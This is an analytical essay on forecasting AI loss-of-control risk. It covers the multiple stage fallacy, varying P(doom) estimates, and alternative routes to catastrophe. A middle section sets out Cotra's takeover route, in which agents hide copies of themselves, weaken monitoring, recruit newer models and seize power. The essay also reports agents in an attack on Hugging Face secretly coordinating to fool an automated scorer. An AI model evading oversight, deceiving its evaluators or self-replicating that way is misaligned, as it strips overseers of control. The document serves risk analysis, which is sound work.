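The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* that people who list stages and multiply their probabilities tend to get answers that are too low. His main example is a forecast from August 2015, in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump had to get through and gave each a 50% chance. After Trump had passed four, the same method would have given him a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets put his chance at 74%, and he won the nomination.

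Yudkowsky thinks such estimates go wrong in three ways:

- **People don't change their minds enough.** They should imagine a world in which the earlier stages have already happened, and ask what that would teach them. Someone who had watched Trump win for months would have learned that many voters liked him.
- **People overlook other routes.** The outcome may be possible even if one of the listed stages never happens.
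- **People avoid extreme probabilities.** A forecaster who gives every plausible stage 70% will get 24% for a story with four stages and 6% for the same story divided into eight.

Not updating can cause a large error. In the two-world example, a forecaster who correctly gave each step a 50% chance, but forgot to update after each one, would put the chance of all four steps at 6% instead of 33%.

Others defend the method. Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer if the probabilities are right, and the scenario does require every added condition to be met. When Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work, Kaufman replied that its figures were already conditional, that no alternative route seemed nearly as likely, and that he would like to see how well the method had worked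 in other cases before anyone called it a fallacy.

One reader answered that it is very hard to condition properly when there are about 30 stages. If somebody were successfully frozen and kept frozen for decades, the most likely explanation might be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry. Such an industry would also be more likely to find a way to revive people, so a forecaster would have to reconsider nearly every later stage.

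Carlsmith anticipated these criticisms but warned that reducing an argument to one or two premises can also mislead, by hiding how many conditions must hold for its conclusion to be true. Carlsmith also tried a version with only three premises, assigning them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gave about 5%. This match is only weak reassurance, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the figures consistent with the original ones.

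The criticism about other routes applies to estimates of whether people will lose control of AI, where leaving those routes out could be the largest error. It doesn't apply to estimates of whether all four steps will happen, because a route without propaganda is a different scenario. The criticism about updating applies to both estimates, and it matters more when the steps have more in common.

### Newer estimates

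People have continued to multiply the probabilities of premises. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) estimates "P(doom)", an informal name for the probability that AI will destroy humanity or do something comparably bad. A follow-up a year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, explains the method. It lists eleven reasons there might be no catastrophe, such as people finding a way to align AI far smarter than themselves, and estimates the chance that all of them fail.

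This chance rose from 37.5% in 2025 to 42.2% in 2026. The final figure rose much more, from 3.38% (the earlier result as reported in the follow-up) to 17.42%, mainly because Robins stopped applying several large downward corrections. The new method takes an average that gives 60% of the weight to superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, whose median forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 0.88%. With the old corrections, the new estimate would have been about 3.8%, so nearly all of the increase came from the change of method rather than from events in the world.

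Estimates from well-known figures vary even more. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.99% and Geoffrey Hinton puts it at 10% to 20%, while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, puts the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hinton told CNN that anybody who gives such numbers "is really just making a wild guess".

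Estimates differ partly because they cover different outcomes. When 59 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential risk estimated the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, their median was 25%. That is far higher than the experts' 10% for a catastrophe under rapid progress, but it includes disempowerment, which people could survive. Most of the people at the meeting had also chosen to work on these risks, so they were probably more worried than other experts.

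None of these figures is an estimate of how likely the four-step chain is, and neither is their average. Jackson and colleagues suggest using such numbers to compare safeguards instead. If one safeguard reduces the risk more than another in several models with different assumptions, that result can help a government choose between them, even if the models' estimates of the total risk differ.

### Cotra's route through an AI company

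In August 2026 Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the attack on Hugging Face, described how AI agents could gain power without any mass propaganda. The route begins inside the company that built them:

1. Agents secretly keep copies of themselves running on the company's computers.
2. They weaken the security and monitoring that might reveal the copies.
3. They recruit newer, more capable models and try to make them loyal to the group.
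4. The company hands more and more of its work to AI, until the agents control its operations and the development of future models.
5. Governments and armies come to depend on these models, which lets the agents seize military or political power.

The order differs from the four-step scenario. The agents evade the company's control before it gives them much authority, and that authority then helps them extend their own control. Nobody has to persuade the public, because the company, governments and armies adopt the systems to get work done.

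Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, and thought the rest could plausibly follow. The secret coordination in the attack on Hugging Face is some evidence for the early steps, but those agents were mostly trying to fool an automated scorer. Cotra thinks agents that set out to deceive human investigators could have hidden much better. That is possible, but the attack did not test whether agents could stay hidden while the company was looking for them.

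There is less evidence for the later steps. Making newer models loyal to a hidden group would require control over how the company trains them, and seizing military power would face the obstacles Steckler describes, such as equipment that only people can operate. Cotra's route is also a chain, and its vivid details can make it seem more likely than it is. If each of its five steps had a 70% chance given the earlier ones, the whole route would have about a 17% chance.

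### Other routes that skip steps

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to human extinction by who, if anyone, intends to kill: nobody, a state, another institution, an individual, or AI itself. It illustrates these possibilities with stories, two of which overlap with the four-step scenario.

In one scenario, countries program fleets of border drones to attack whenever an enemy crosses certain lines, and a small violation sets off a flash war that kills almost everyone. This scenario goes almost directly from delegation to catastrophe. It does not require AI that pursues its own goals, because the drones follow the rules people gave them.

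In the other story, nobody intends to kill anyone. Robots take over most jobs, gain legal rights, and eventually outnumber people as consumers and voters. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and people no longer have the money or votes to prevent it. Persuasion plays a small part, because many of the robots argue for their own rights, but no propaganda campaign leads people to automate the economy.

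Both stories are about extinction, which is much worse than a loss of control, and neither includes evidence of how likely it is. But they show that blocking one route to extinction can leave others open. A law against automated weapons might stop the drone war but would not protect the farmland.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* warns that listing many alternative routes to an event can make it seem too likely, just as listing many stages can make it seem too unlikely. Suppose there are four routes to a loss of control, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 94%. If they depend on the same risky and safe worlds as before, it is only 67%, because the routes tend to succeed or fail together. The common cause that makes a chain more likely therefore makes it less likely that at least one route succeeds.

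### From the chain to the total risk

The total chance of losing control is the chance of the full chain plus the chance of losing control in any other way. With four independent steps at 50% each, the full chain accounts for about 6 percentage points of the 50% chance of losing control. The other 44 points come from futures in which at least one earlier step never happened. In the two-world example, the chain accounts for 33 points and other futures for 17. The total risk is therefore at least as high as the chain's probability, and can be many times higher.

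If a government stopped all AI propaganda, the four-step chain would become impossible, but the chance of losing control in both of these examples would still be 50%, because propaganda did not cause any of the later steps. Stopping propaganda would reduce the risk only to the extent that persuasion makes people delegate more or makes it harder for them to intervene.

Evidence about one step likewise affects the likelihood of only the routes that include it. The finding that AI can out-persuade champion debaters makes the four-step scenario more plausible, but it doesn't make agents more likely to succeed in hiding copies of themselves on a company's computers. The experiment in which eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's views counts against the four-step scenario but not against Cotra's route.

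Evidence about a common cause is the exception. In the two-world example, learning that persuasion has happened raises the estimated chance of losing control from 50% to 82%, because it suggests that we live in the risky world. In reality, the effect depends on whether persuasive AI is a sign of generally capable AI. Persuasiveness may be a poor sign, since special training can make even a small model persuasive. A test of whether agents can keep a hidden copy running while a company searches for it would be much more informative about Cotra's route than another persuasion experiment.
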